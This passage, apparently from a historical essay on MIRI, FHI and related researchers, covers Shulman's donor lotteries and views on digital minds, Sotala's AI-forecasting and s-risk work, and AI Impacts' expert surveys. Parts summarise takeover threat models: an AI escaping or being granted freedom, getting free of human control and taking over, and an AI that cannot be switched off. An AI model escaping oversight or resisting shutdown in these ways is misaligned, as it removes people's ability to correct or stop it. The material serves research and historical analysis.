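| Chance of surviving 1,000 years | 37% | 87% |
| Chance of surviving a million years | Practically zero | 87% |
| Expected extra years from removing this year's risk | 1 | About 870 |

Removing one year's risk adds 0.1% to the expected length of the future in both columns, but the future in the second column is hundreds of times longer. Someone who thinks civilisation is doomed anyway therefore has much less reason to protect it now.

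GiveWell recorded four reasons to expect the risk to fall. Many dangers come from new technologies, and eventually there will be few left to invent. Violence has declined over history, as Steven Pinker has argued, and cooperation has grown. Settlements in space would be so far apart that one accident would be unlikely to destroy them all. Better surveillance or lie detection could make it harder for a small group to cause a disaster and make rivals less suspicious of each other.

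Some of these reasons are weaker than others. Distance protects against a local accident, but less well against an enemy that can also cross space, as a hostile AI might. Surveillance that can stop every dangerous group could also keep a tyranny in power. A permanent tyranny would itself be an existential catastrophe under the definition GiveWell recorded, which includes drastic and permanent damage to civilisation's potential.

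Shulman nonetheless expected "Earth-derived civilization" to exist in a million years. The term also covers a civilisation of machines that had replaced humanity, so he could hold this view and still be very worried about AI.

He did think AI was the largest existential risk, because an AI catastrophe would be unusually likely to become permanent. Nuclear winter weakens with time and the survivors can rebuild, whereas a dangerous AI would become more capable. The risk of permanent catastrophe is the chance that the disaster happens multiplied by the chance that it is permanent if it happens. If, again only for illustration, nuclear war has a 20% chance of happening and a 1% chance of then ending civilisation for good, the overall risk is 0.2%. If an AI catastrophe has only a 5% chance of happening but a 50% chance of being permanent, the overall risk is 2.5%.

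GiveWell's notes contain no figures of this kind from Shulman. His argument supports a high second number for AI, at least if nobody can switch the system off, but it is little help in estimating the first. He also warned that published estimates of existential risk are probably too high on average, since people who think a risk is large are more likely to write about it.

In Shulman's view, more money does not always help. Governments had successfully funded the search for dangerous asteroids, where the methods were known and a bad policy could not make an impact more likely. Nuclear weapons already received billions of dollars a year, and some of the proposed policies could increase the danger.

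Shulman knew of no major philanthropist who worked on catastrophic risks mainly for the sake of future generations. FHI's budget was only $1.1 million a year, including Oxford's overheads. Academic grants kept it going but often pulled its research towards funders' interests. He thought many people in the effective altruism movement, which tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible, would donate to reduce these risks if GiveWell recommended a recipient.

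### Open Philanthropy and donor lotteries

Karnofsky (2016) wrote that he first encountered the idea of AI risk in 2007, the year he and Elie Hassenfeld started GiveWell. Shulman later became an adviser to Open Philanthropy, and his EA Forum biography lists this role alongside his post at FHI. He also managed a $5 million discretionary fund, from which he could make grants on his own judgment. His influence on Open Philanthropy's decisions is hard to measure because an adviser's name need not appear on a grant.

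His best-known idea for small donors is the donor lottery, a concept the EA Forum biography credits to him. According to the *Timeline of Carl Shulman publications*, he published a post in January 2014 whose title suggests that small donors who envy the opportunities of big ones "can go to Las Vegas, or Wall Street". He proposed a lottery in March 2016 and posted a demonstration with answers to common questions that December.

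Gambling in Las Vegas to become a big donor loses money for charity on average. An American roulette wheel has 38 pockets, and a winning bet on one number returns 36 times the stake. A donor who bets $5,000 has a 1 in 38 chance of ending up with $180,000 to give away. The average result is $4,737, a loss of $263.

In a donor lottery, no casino takes a share of the money. Suppose 20 people each put in $5,000, making a pot of $100,000. One of them, drawn at random, decides which charities receive all of it, but cannot keep any. Each participant has a 5% chance of directing $100,000, so on average each directs $5,000, the same amount as they would have alone.

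The lottery saves research time. Choosing a charity well takes about as long for $5,000 as for $100,000. If it takes 100 hours, 20 careful donors choosing separately would spend 2,000 hours in total, but with the lottery only the winner has to spend the 100 hours.

This can be written as a formula. Let D be the donation, P the pot and C the cost of the research, and let g be the share by which research improves the results of a gift. A donor in the lottery has a D/P chance of winning and does the research only after winning. Compared with giving without any research, the expected benefit is

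(D/P) × (gP − C) = D × (g − C/P).

If research improves a gift by 10% and the donor's 100 hours are worth $20 each, then g is 0.1 and C is $2,000. For a donation of $5,000, the results are:

| Pot | Chance of winning | Expected benefit of research |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 (giving alone) | 100% | −$1,500 |
| $20,000 | 25% | $0 |
| $100,000 | 5% | $400 |
| $500,000 | 1% | $480 |

The research is not worthwhile for a donor acting alone, because it costs $2,000 and improves the gift by only $500. It is clearly worthwhile for a pot of $100,000. A fairly modest pot provides most of the benefit, which cannot exceed gD, or $500, however large the lottery becomes.

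The risk that someone with bad judgment will win is less of a problem than people often think, because the other 19 donors would have given away their $95,000 anyway. The lottery doesn't change their average influence or yours. It makes the outcome worse only if people choose more carelessly when they win than they would have on their own, and a larger sum should make most people more careful.

A better objection is that the argument considers only averages, so it suits donors who value a 5% chance of directing $100,000 the same as a certain $5,000. This is reasonable if the cause is so large that the last dollar does as much good as the first, but not if the recipient is a village clinic that needs $5,000 and has no use for more. Some donors also give because they want a connection with a particular charity, and 19 out of 20 participants won't get to direct any money.

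The organiser must also find enough participants. If only 12 people join the $100,000 lottery, they contribute $60,000. A wealthy guarantor can promise the other $40,000 in return for a 40% chance of deciding where the pot goes. This keeps everyone's odds fair, and the guarantor gives no more than $40,000.

### The moral status of digital minds

Shulman's work for donors raised the question of whose welfare matters. In September 2013 he compared how brain mass and neurons are distributed among humans and farmed animals, and in 2015 he considered the implications of weighting insects by their brains. In August 2016 Muehlhauser, by then at Open Philanthropy, interviewed him for an investigation into which beings deserve moral concern. They discussed mental procedures people might use to examine their moral intuitions.

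In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Shulman and Bostrom asked how people should live beside conscious machines that could benefit from resources far more than people can. A digital mind might need little to live on, and it might copy itself in minutes and think much faster than a person. If it thought 1,000 times as fast, it would have 1,000 years of experience in one calendar year. Anyone who wants to create the greatest total welfare may then have to give machines almost all resources.

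Shulman and Bostrom thought a compromise could satisfy both sides surprisingly well. If digital minds received 99.99% of all resources, the outcome would be nearly perfect for someone who cared only about total welfare. The remaining 0.01% might still make people very rich, because machines could greatly enlarge the economy. If the economy grew a millionfold, that share would be 100 times the size of today's.

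The arithmetic holds only if the growth happens and the machines cannot use their share to take the rest. The case for giving them anything also depends on whether software can have experiences. If it cannot, the compromise gives nearly everything to things that feel nothing, but if it can, refusing to share could wrong an enormous number of beings.

He also returned to the very long-term future in "AGI and Lock-in" (October 2022), which Forethought lists as co-written with Lukas Finnveden and Jess Riedel. The paper is about whether advanced AI could preserve a society's values or institutions for millions of years or more. Such lock-in would give civilisation the stability he had expected in 2013, but it would preserve bad values as easily as good ones.

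His affiliation with FHI ended no later than April 2024, when the institute closed. That summer 80,000 Hours published a two-part interview with him about the economy and government after human-level AI. By 2025 he was director of research at Situational Awareness, an investment fund that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner had founded to profit from the growth of AI.

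## Kaj Sotala: from surveys of AI risk to research on suffering

Kaj Sotala worked remotely for the Singularity Institute while he was a student at the University of Helsinki, where he earned a bachelor's degree in cognitive science and then a master's in computer science. Of his two main projects for the institute, one collected other people's written forecasts of when AI would arrive, and the other collected their proposals for making it safe. He later joined an organisation whose researchers worry more about suffering on a vast scale than about human extinction.

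### His post at the institute

Sotala had been giving conference talks on the dangers of AI since 2009. In July 2012, Muehlhauser (2012) reported in *Revisiting SI's 2011 strategic plan* that the institute had hired nearly a dozen remote researchers over the past year, a few of whom, such as Sotala, worked full-time. Late that year the institute made Sotala a research fellow, which was a salaried post, though his salary is not public.

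The institute had little money for strategy work at the time. Muehlhauser admitted in the same post that it had done little to estimate the risk from AI, and wished he had the money to hire someone to do so. Salamon was busy with CFAR but was building a simple computer model of AI risk.

Sotala was an author of three of the four peer-reviewed papers that the institute's research fellows published in 2012. Besides the study of predictions, he wrote about the advantages a digital mind would have over a human one and, with Harri Valpola, about several minds merging into one.

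It is not clear when Sotala left, and no known document dates his departure to 2013. That year MIRI published his survey of responses to AI risk and his long blog post on scientists who had worried about the ethics of their work. The post drew about 4,500 page views by MIRI's count. MIRI could have published his work after he was off the payroll, however. He had left by 30 April 2014, when MIRI announced a paper to which he had contributed "during his time as a MIRI researcher". MIRI gave no date or reason for his departure, though it had for Shulman's. Sotala may have left before MIRI announced its new priorities in April 2013, or as much as a year afterwards.

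### Collecting and coding the predictions

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI, which Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute had built by searching the literature from the 1950s onwards. Many of the predictions had no date. Some were conditional, such as the claim that an AI that is easy to copy and cheap to run would cause mass unemployment. Others were plans for building an AI, or claims about the field as a whole. Only 95 gave a date for human-level AI.

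Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year. If someone gave a range, he took the middle and rounded down, so "2030 to 2045" would become 2037. If someone gave a year with a 50% chance, he used that year, and for a group of experts he used the median answer. A few people had predicted something below human level and about as many something far above it, so he didn't adjust those dates. Phrases like "within thirty years" might mean a range or a deadline, so he judged each one from the text.

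The rules are reasonable, but only one person applied them, so nobody knows how often a second reader would have picked a different year. Armstrong and Sotala published the spreadsheet and invited readers to apply the rules themselves.

Counting a whole survey as one prediction is a bigger problem. Donald Michie's 1970s survey of computer scientists seems to make up one of the database's 95 entries, although it covered about ten times as many people as the known public predictions from before 1980. Its results suggest that most computer scientists of the time did not expect human-level AI by 2014. The database is therefore mostly evidence about people who publish predictions, and they may well be more optimistic than their colleagues.

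### What the dates looked like

The dates varied enormously. Gaps of fifty years between one expert prediction and another were common, and seven predictions put human-level AI after 2100.

People have long suspected that forecasters always place AI 15 to 25 years away, which is near enough to make their work seem relevant but too far off for anyone to prove them wrong during their current careers. Armstrong and Sotala found that 21 of the 62 predictions they classed as expert (34%) put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). They considered the expert figure weak evidence that experts prefer that range.

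They found no support for the "Maes-Garreau law", the theory that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. About 17% would have done so if the predictions had been spread evenly over the sixty years around that date.

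Armstrong and Sotala also looked at 15 predictions that had already failed. The pattern resembled that of the other predictions, and they took this as a sign that recent forecasters were making the same mistakes as earlier ones. But a prediction could fail by 2012 only if its date had passed, so the group could not include a forecast made in 2005 for 2025, however poorly reasoned. The resemblance shows only that earlier and recent forecasters tended to look about equally far ahead.

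### Why they expected forecasters to do badly

Armstrong and Sotala had reasons apart from the data to expect poor forecasts. According to research on expertise, people develop good judgment when they face similar problems repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right. Someone forecasting AI faces a unique event and may wait decades for feedback. Of the ten conditions that Armstrong and Sotala listed as good for expert judgment, only one, that everyone expects some errors, clearly held for AI forecasts.

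They also distinguished "grind", progress that comes from enough work and money, from "insight", which requires new ideas. Project managers can often estimate grind quite well. Insight is much harder to estimate, and mathematicians seldom predict when someone will prove a famous conjecture. Many forecasters had assumed that AI would arrive once computers matched some property of the brain, such as its operations per second. This treats AI as grind, but few of them had argued that it needed no new ideas. Shulman and Sandberg thought that rare ideas might be the bottleneck, so they would have rejected the assumption that none were needed.

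Some forecasts extend a trend without explaining it. To test these, Armstrong and Sotala suggested imagining that history had gone a little differently and asking whether the trend would have survived. Moore's law did well, since it seemed to depend mainly on a market economy and the absence of major catastrophes. Robin Hanson's model, which predicts another technological revolution from the timing of earlier ones, did worse. If the Industrial Revolution happened when it did because of a fluke, such as the life of Martin Luther, its date is poor evidence for a regular series of revolutions.

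The philosopher John Lucas argued that AI is impossible because a machine could not recognise the truth of its own Gödel sentence, which in effect states that it has no proof. Armstrong and Sotala replaced this with a weaker, testable prediction that self-reference will be a problem for advanced AI and that programmers will have to deal with it somehow. MIRI's mathematicians worked on a problem of exactly this kind, the Löbian obstacle.

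### The misread column

The comparison of experts with non-experts, mentioned in connection with Salamon's chapter, is based on a mistake. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, had been working with the same data and pointed out in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016) that the public spreadsheet does not record who was an expert.

It does record how each person arrived at a prediction. One of the eight possible answers was "expert authority", which seems to have covered both experts relying on their own intuition and non-experts relying on experts. This label was given to 62 predictions, matching the number of supposed experts in the paper, and not to the other 33. Sotala agreed that he and Armstrong must have misread the column.

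As a result, Ray Kurzweil, I. J. Good, Hans Moravec and two other people appeared on both sides of the comparison. The AI researchers Marcus Hutter and Ben Goertzel counted as non-experts, while the journalist Brad Darrach counted as an expert. Grace thought that about 10 of the 95 entries were obviously doubtful, and another 30 were doubtful for other reasons.

The sample was also too small to show that the groups were alike, even with the right labels. With 62 predictions in one group and 33 in the other, the five-point gap between 34% and 39% has a margin of error of about 20 points.

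Armstrong then sorted the predictions into four groups by the forecaster's background. Grace published his results with her correction:

| Forecasters | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

These groups do look different. AGI researchers chose the range of 10 to 25 years twice as often as AI researchers did, perhaps because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it. Armstrong warned that the data were extremely sparse but still saw a clear preference for that range in every group except "others". The preference is weak among AI researchers, since nearly as many of their predictions were more than 75 years ahead. The range is also wider than the original 16 to 25 years, so the 36% in the last row can't confirm the earlier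 34%.

In *Academic Papers*, a list on his website, Sotala thanks Grace and calls one of the paper's conclusions flawed, but considers the overall conclusion mostly unaffected. MIRI was too sweeping when it later added a note to the Singularity Institute's December 2012 newsletter stating that the paper's findings rest on a dataset error.

Sotala is right about the overall conclusion. Forecasters disagreed by decades and had no feedback to learn from, regardless of which ones were experts. But the study cannot show whether knowing about AI helps people predict it. Even without the error, it could hardly have shown this, because it compared how far away people thought AI was rather than how accurate they were, and most of the predicted dates had not yet arrived.

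Two years before the correction, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examined five well-known cases: the 1956 Dartmouth conference that launched AI as a field, Hubert Dreyfus's criticism of AI, John Searle's Chinese Room argument, a book by Kurzweil, and Stephen Omohundro's paper on the drives AI systems would tend to have. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that experts are generally overconfident, that explicit models do better than expert judgment, and that all AI predictions need more uncertainty.

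The Chinese Room is an odd case because it hardly looks like a prediction. Searle argued that running a program is not enough for a mind. Armstrong and Sotala had already explained in 2012 that someone who accepts this argument should predict that an AI made from a modified human brain will seem conscious more readily than one made from algorithms alone.

### The survey of responses to AI risk

Sotala wrote his second large survey, *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who had once been a visiting fellow at the institute. Before it appeared, MIRI cited it as one reason to spend less on expository work. MIRI published it as a technical report in 2013, and the journal *Physica Scripta* published a version in 2015.

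Sotala and Yampolskiy sorted the proposals by whether safety was supposed to come from society, external constraints on the AI, or the AI's own design.

Yampolskiy had made a proposal of the social kind with Joshua Fox, a research associate of the institute. They wanted review boards with the power to restrict dangerous AGI research, much as an ethics board can stop a dangerous medical trial. A board can act before anyone has solved the technical problem. However, researchers elsewhere might carry on, and strict rules in one country could let a less careful one take the lead. A board that could stop research everywhere would avoid this, but people would need a reason to trust it.

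External constraints limit what an AI can do, whatever it wants.

Design proposals try to give the AI motives that make it safe. In one example, value learning, programmers build an AI that works out human values from evidence about people, rather than writing down a list of those values themselves. This might avoid a weakness of fixed rules. An AI that must never lie could still mislead people with carefully chosen truths, while one that had learned why people object to lying might not. But human behaviour is poor evidence of human values. If an AI watches a smoker who keeps trying to give up, it has to decide whether the cigarettes or the attempts to stop show what the smoker wants.

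Sotala and Yampolskiy found serious problems with many of the proposals but thought several deserved more study. They saw regulation as one of the more useful near-term measures, but for the long term they put more hope in AI with safe motives, including through value learning. Although MIRI counted the survey as strategic and expository work, its conclusions were fairly close to the aim of Friendly AI research, but not to the particular mathematics MIRI had chosen.

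### Teaching an AI human concepts

Sotala then worked on part of the value learning problem himself. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Kaj Sotala*, a Future of Life Institute page, describes Sotala's project on whether AI systems can learn concepts the way people do. The recommended grant was $20,000 for a literature review and some experiments. Sotala was particularly interested in deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. He also presented workshop papers on concept learning in 2015 and on defining human values in 2016.

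He reasoned that an AI has to understand human values to respect them, and that this requires concepts similar to ours. An AI told to protect people, for example, should count a patient in a coma as a person but not a shop-window dummy. If its concept of a person differs from ours in unusual cases, it may follow the instruction faithfully and still do something terrible.

Besides having concepts similar to those of humans, the AI must care about the things those concepts refer to. A con man, for example, can understand trust and still abuse it. Sotala's project did not directly address this requirement.

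Kumar lists Sotala's employer as the Foundational Research Institute, so Sotala had joined it by September 2016, though the exact date is unclear. The page also lists a MIRI email address for him. He may still have had some connection there, or may have kept an old account.

### Suffering on an astronomical scale

Researchers at the Foundational Research Institute studied how to prevent what they called risks of astronomical suffering, or s-risks. An s-risk is the risk of a future with vastly more suffering than there has ever been on Earth. A future in which humanity flourished while trillions of other minds were in agony would count, but human extinction in itself would not, because dead people do not suffer. The institute has since changed its name, and a notice listed with the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2025* (2025) records the change.

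Sotala and Lukas Gloor argued in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017) that s-risks are about as severe and as probable as extinction risks, and that people with very different values have reason to prevent them.

An AI far more capable than humans could cause such suffering without meaning any harm. Some of the programs it runs to do its work might be able to suffer. It might also simulate people in great detail, perhaps to predict how they will behave. If it simulated a trillion people and 1% of them were in pain, that would be ten billion, more than the number of people alive today. Or people might build the future they wanted but overlook terrible suffering in it.

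Such an AI could also use the same power to stop others from causing suffering. Sotala and Gloor therefore thought that some ordinary work on AI safety would also reduce s-risks, and that further safeguards might target s-risks specifically.

Their claim about probability is the hardest to defend, because the scenarios with suffering programs and simulated people depend on software being able to feel, as does Shulman and Bostrom's case for sharing resources with digital minds. An AI could cause human extinction whether or not software can feel.

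In its 2023 fundraising appeal, the Center on Long-Term Risk gave donors several reasons to support it. They might give special weight to suffering and care about the far future, or they might doubt that the future will be good enough, on average, for preventing extinction to take priority over improving the quality of life in it. The center also argued that extra money is more useful because few organisations work on the problem directly.

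The main objection is that nobody knows whether trying to reduce s-risks does more good than harm. One participant in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk* had become increasingly convinced that "we are clueless" about whether such efforts reduce or increase expected suffering. Another view in the discussion is that an action's effects after the first hundred years or so are negligible. If so, the far future gives donors little reason to choose this work over helping animals now.

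Safety research could backfire. An AI that almost shares human values might create a great many beings like people and treat them badly, while an AI whose goals have nothing to do with people might have no reason to create any. Suppose the research raises the chance of a good future from 10% to 30%, but also raises the chance of such a near miss from 1% to 3%. Someone concerned mainly with extinction would probably welcome it, but someone concerned mainly with suffering might not, because the risk of a near miss has tripled. These numbers are invented and, as the objector points out, the chance of a near miss might just as well go down.

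The objection is weaker against more specific work. The center's planned focuses for 2021 included bargaining between AI systems and malevolence. The work on malevolence included studying how an AI could come to want to create suffering. Preventing this seems much more likely to reduce suffering than to increase it.

### Many routes to disaster

Sotala's *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018), a chapter in a book that Yampolskiy edited, returned to the general case for worrying about AI. Sotala argued that each step toward an AI catastrophe has alternatives, any one of which would be enough, and this is what "disjunctive" means. For example, an AI might gain its freedom by escaping, or its owners might give it more and more freedom because that is profitable. He was answering critics, who often treat a catastrophe as a chain of unlikely steps in which the AI becomes vastly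 intelligent, gets free of human control and takes over the world.

He also questioned how powerful an AI has to be to pose a serious threat. Bostrom had written about a "decisive strategic advantage", enough power to dominate the world completely. Sotala added the idea of a "major strategic advantage", enough to put human society at risk of catastrophe. An AI could reach that level well before it was superintelligent, perhaps with only one dangerous ability.

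The arithmetic is the reverse of the example that went with The Uncertain Future, where a story with five likely steps turned out to be improbable. If there are five independent routes to disaster, each with a 10% chance, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%.

The total risk also depends heavily on whether the routes are independent. Suppose that all five routes are open only if the AI has harmful goals, which has a 20% chance, and that each route then has a 50% chance of leading to disaster. Each still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one disaster is now 0.2 × (1 − 0.5⁵), or 19%. A long list of routes therefore adds less to the total risk than it seems to if the routes share a cause. People also tend to give an event a higher probability when it is split into parts, so a list like Sotala's can lead readers to overestimate the risk.

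The latest research paper on his list is "Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization" (2019), which he wrote with 13 others, including Armstrong, Hanson, Sandberg and Yampolskiy. He has since left research as a job and now earns his living as an emotion coach and by writing on Substack. On LessWrong, he says he formerly did research for MIRI and the Center on Long-Term Risk.

He posted 20 pieces on LessWrong between August 2025 and early August 2026. Judging by their titles, six are about AI models, and others cover subjects such as therapy, defensiveness and laptop stands. In December 2025 he explained how he had stopped being sure that large language models "are just making up their internal experience", and added in the title that the topic was still confusing.

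## Strategy work that remained at MIRI

MIRI kept publishing strategy work after announcing its turn to mathematics in April 2013. Luke Muehlhauser, the executive director who made the announcement, wrote much of that work, and Katja Grace wrote a paper for MIRI later that year. MIRI reduced its strategy work in 2014 and returned to the subject ten years later, after concluding that governments would have to stop the development of advanced AI.

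### What MIRI produced in 2013

In his review of 2013 for MIRI, Muehlhauser listed 12 papers and book chapters, 23 analytical blog posts and 16 interviews with experts as strategic or expository research. That is a lot for an organisation that ended the year with five full-time employees. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, four of them, including Muehlhauser, did management or operations work, and the fifth was Yudkowsky. MIRI no longer had a full-time strategy researcher.

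MIRI did less new work under its new priorities than the list suggests. The four book chapters date from 2011 and 2012. Of the eight papers, Shulman co-wrote two, on embryo selection and AI races, and Sotala co-wrote another. Muehlhauser wrote 15 of the 23 posts and Yudkowsky six. Sotala and Steven Kaas wrote one each, so Kaas's 2010 paper on software minds was not his last work for the organisation.

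Muehlhauser estimated that a short post took 5 to 25 hours and an in-depth one 10 to 60. At those rates, the 14 short and nine in-depth posts took between 160 and 890 hours in total, which is less than half a year's work for one person.

Interviews took even less staff time, a few hours each, and Muehlhauser planned to publish at least four a month in 2014. He used them to meet researchers and to test MIRI's assumptions, but he seldom learned anything that changed his mind much. Greg Morrisett, a computer scientist, agreed with MIRI that mathematical proofs make software more secure but don't guarantee that it is safe. Hadi Esmaeilzadeh, who studies computer chips, slightly changed MIRI's view of how long Moore's law would last.

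Muehlhauser thought that humanity had already made most of the easy discoveries about the future of AI. He wrote that it might now take "10 PhD theses worth of work" to get a 2:1 update on one important question. A 2:1 update doubles the odds of a hypothesis, which would raise its probability from 50% to 67%, or from 10% to 18%.

Ten four-year theses would take 40 years of work, which MIRI could not have paid for. That is a good reason to want universities involved, but a weaker reason to think the research isn't worth doing, because a modest change in a probability estimate can decide a close question. For example, a donor who would fund work on regulation only if AI were at least 60% likely to arrive within 20 years should start funding it if their estimate rises from 50% to 67%.

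His main conclusion was that MIRI should write up what it already knew before doing new strategic research. MIRI and FHI had an unusually large backlog of finished ideas that nobody had explained clearly. Wei Dai had complained about this backlog in September. Explaining an old idea takes less work than producing a new one, which has to be researched and then explained.

He also planned for MIRI to decide what to write by asking intelligent critics, such as AI researchers or very rich donors, for their main objections. MIRI would write a reply and then talk to the critics again. If they still held an objection after a clear reply, MIRI's own thinking might be mistaken.

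Muehlhauser could not say how much good this work had done. His post "When Will AI Be Created?" had the most page views, about 15,500, but MIRI had no measure of whether the work had changed anyone's research or decisions.

### Leaving strategy to other organisations

In June 2014 MIRI decided to finish a few strategy projects and then do less strategy work. MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) leaves most strategic research to FHI. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute would help with this research if they hired researchers, which was still uncertain.

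MIRI was more confident in mathematics than it had been a year earlier. Its researchers had made progress on several problems and did not feel they were running out of things to try. Other organisations were also persuading AI researchers that the dangers were real. Some of those researchers had begun asking what they and their students could work on, and MIRI wanted to have an answer for them.

Muehlhauser's reviews for 2013 and 2014 allow a rough comparison.

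| Published work | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy papers and book chapters | 12 | 5 |
| Strategy analyses, mostly blog posts | 23 | 15 |
| Interviews with experts | 16 | 54 |
| Technical papers and reports | 10 | 14 |

The interviews make the decline in strategy work harder to see. MIRI explained in the 2014 review that its staff had begun nearly all of them in 2013 or early 2014, and that by mid-2014 it had stopped prioritizing them because each new one added less.

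The number of papers also fell more steeply than it appears. Muehlhauser counted two papers, including Shulman and Bostrom's paper on embryos, in both years. Excluding those two and the book chapters from 2011 and 2012, the number fell from eight to three.

MIRI hired the mathematical researchers Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares in April 2014 and Patrick LaVictoire in March 2015, increasing its technical staff from one to four in about a year. When it hired LaVictoire, MIRI was still finishing two large pieces of strategy research. Strategy work therefore continued after April 2013, but within two years it had become a small part of what MIRI did.

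Muehlhauser, MIRI's main strategy writer, left in 2015 for GiveWell, where he became a researcher on its Open Philanthropy Project, which Shulman also advised. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* credits Muehlhauser with making MIRI more professional and improving its reputation with donors. Soares took over as executive director and steered MIRI further towards technical research.

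Muehlhauser later returned to strategy work at Open Philanthropy, where he led grantmaking on AI governance and policy and the organisation could pay many other people to do strategy work. In April 2023 he published twelve tentative ideas for American AI policy. He suggested that the government track advanced chips, license the development of the most capable models, and require a way to shut down large computing clusters quickly.

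### Grace on the speed of algorithmic progress

Grace's paper, "Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains", followed from a question Yudkowsky had raised earlier in 2013, in "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", about how much each improvement in an AI would help it make the next one. Muehlhauser and Salamon's case for an intelligence explosion depends on this ratio, which they call r. Since no such AI existed to measure, Grace looked at how quickly human researchers had improved their algorithms.

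Muehlhauser hoped that describing such questions would lead other researchers to take them up. He admitted that in this case, although Yudkowsky's paper had made Grace's possible, MIRI had still had to commission hers.

Grace collected records of progress in six areas:

- solving Boolean satisfiability problems, which ask whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once
- playing chess and Go
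- factoring large numbers
- simulating physical systems
- operations research, which includes finding the best schedule or the cheapest route
- machine learning

Progress in these areas has no common unit. Game-playing programs have ratings, for example, while a factoring method is better if it can handle larger numbers or finish sooner. Grace therefore compared the gains from better algorithms with the gains from faster hardware within each area. She found that the gains from algorithms had been roughly 50% to 100% as large as those from hardware.

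Since speed-ups multiply, it is natural to read that range in powers of ten. If hardware makes a calculation 1,000 times faster over some period, which is three powers of ten, better algorithms would contribute between 1.5 and 3 powers of ten, making it another 32 to 1,000 times faster. On this reading, algorithms account for between a third and a half of all progress, so if hardware stopped improving and everything else stayed the same, progress would continue at that fraction of its old speed.

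Grace also found that the improvements were mostly small and fairly smooth over the years. This counts somewhat against Shulman and Sandberg's suggestion that progress in AI depends on rare ideas, since rare ideas should produce long flat stretches and sudden jumps. But a field could improve its existing methods smoothly while still lacking an idea that would let machines do something new, and Grace studied areas that already had working programs to measure.

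The paper could not settle Yudkowsky's question. Over the periods Grace studied, researchers got better computers to experiment on and, in many fields, more colleagues. Her records show how fast algorithms improved under those conditions, but not how much faster they would have improved with twice the effort, which one would need to know to predict the effect of machines joining the research. The data were also noisy. Still, the paper gave MIRI some numbers on a question it had previously addressed mostly with arguments.

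### AI Impacts and its expert surveys

MIRI hired Grace part-time in 2014. The same year, she started AI Impacts, a project on the future of AI, with Paul Christiano. She also ran an online reading group on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which MIRI used to prepare its reading guide.

MIRI paid for AI Impacts articles with money donors had given for that purpose, and in early 2015 it expected to stop when the money ran out. It was unwilling to spend its general funds on strategic research, but Muehlhauser wrote that it was happy to support such research if someone else funded it and the work took little management. AI Impacts later continued as a separate group under MIRI's legal and financial umbrella.

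AI Impacts became best known for its surveys of AI researchers. Armstrong and Sotala had relied on published predictions, which came from people who chose to join the public debate. Grace and her colleagues instead wrote to everyone who had recently published at certain leading conferences. Most did not reply, and those who did may differ from the rest.

They asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines would be able to take over every occupation. The table gives the years by which the combined forecasts reached a 50% chance.

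| Year of survey | Researchers who answered | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

In 2023 the answers to the two questions were 69 years apart, though they should have been nearly the same. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that does every task better and more cheaply can do every job. People may have thought of different obstacles when they pictured whole jobs, but they can't have had a settled date in mind that they would give in answer to either question.

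The forecasts can also change quickly. The date for every task hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey. Respondents answered that survey in October 2023, so they knew about ChatGPT but not about anything released since.

The surveys are more informative about how researchers feel than about when AI will arrive. Between 38% and 51% of respondents in 2023, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Worry about AI was therefore common in the field, whether or not the forecast dates are right. In 2013, MIRI had listed such worries among the assumptions that made it hard to interest academics in strategic research.

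### Policy ahead of research

MIRI's technical programme changed several times after Muehlhauser left. In 2017 MIRI started a new line of research that involved more engineering. In 2018, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, it began keeping much of its research private by default, in case the results helped people build dangerous AI. Soares reported in December 2020 that the 2017 line of research had largely failed.

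In January 2024 Malo Bourgon, who had become chief executive the year before, announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. MIRI's main aim was now an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people.

MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) gives two reasons. MIRI had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve the technical problem in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments would agree to stop. Bourgon had written in a statement to the US Senate that, after more than a decade of research, humanity was nowhere near knowing how to make advanced AI systems do what people intend, and that the work might take several generations.

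Much of the new hope came from events in 2023. GPT-4 impressed some of MIRI's staff more than they had expected. In *Time*, Yudkowsky called for a worldwide ban on large training runs, and the response surprised MIRI. The heads of the leading AI companies signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. When MIRI polled its researchers that autumn, their median estimate was that AI with broadly human abilities would arrive in nine years. The average was 14.6 years, partly because one person estimated 52.

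At least one staff member disagreed with the new priorities. This researcher accepted a short-term push on policy but thought MIRI's comparative advantage was still in research, especially technical work that regulators could use. In 2013, MIRI had cited comparative advantage to justify choosing mathematics over strategy.

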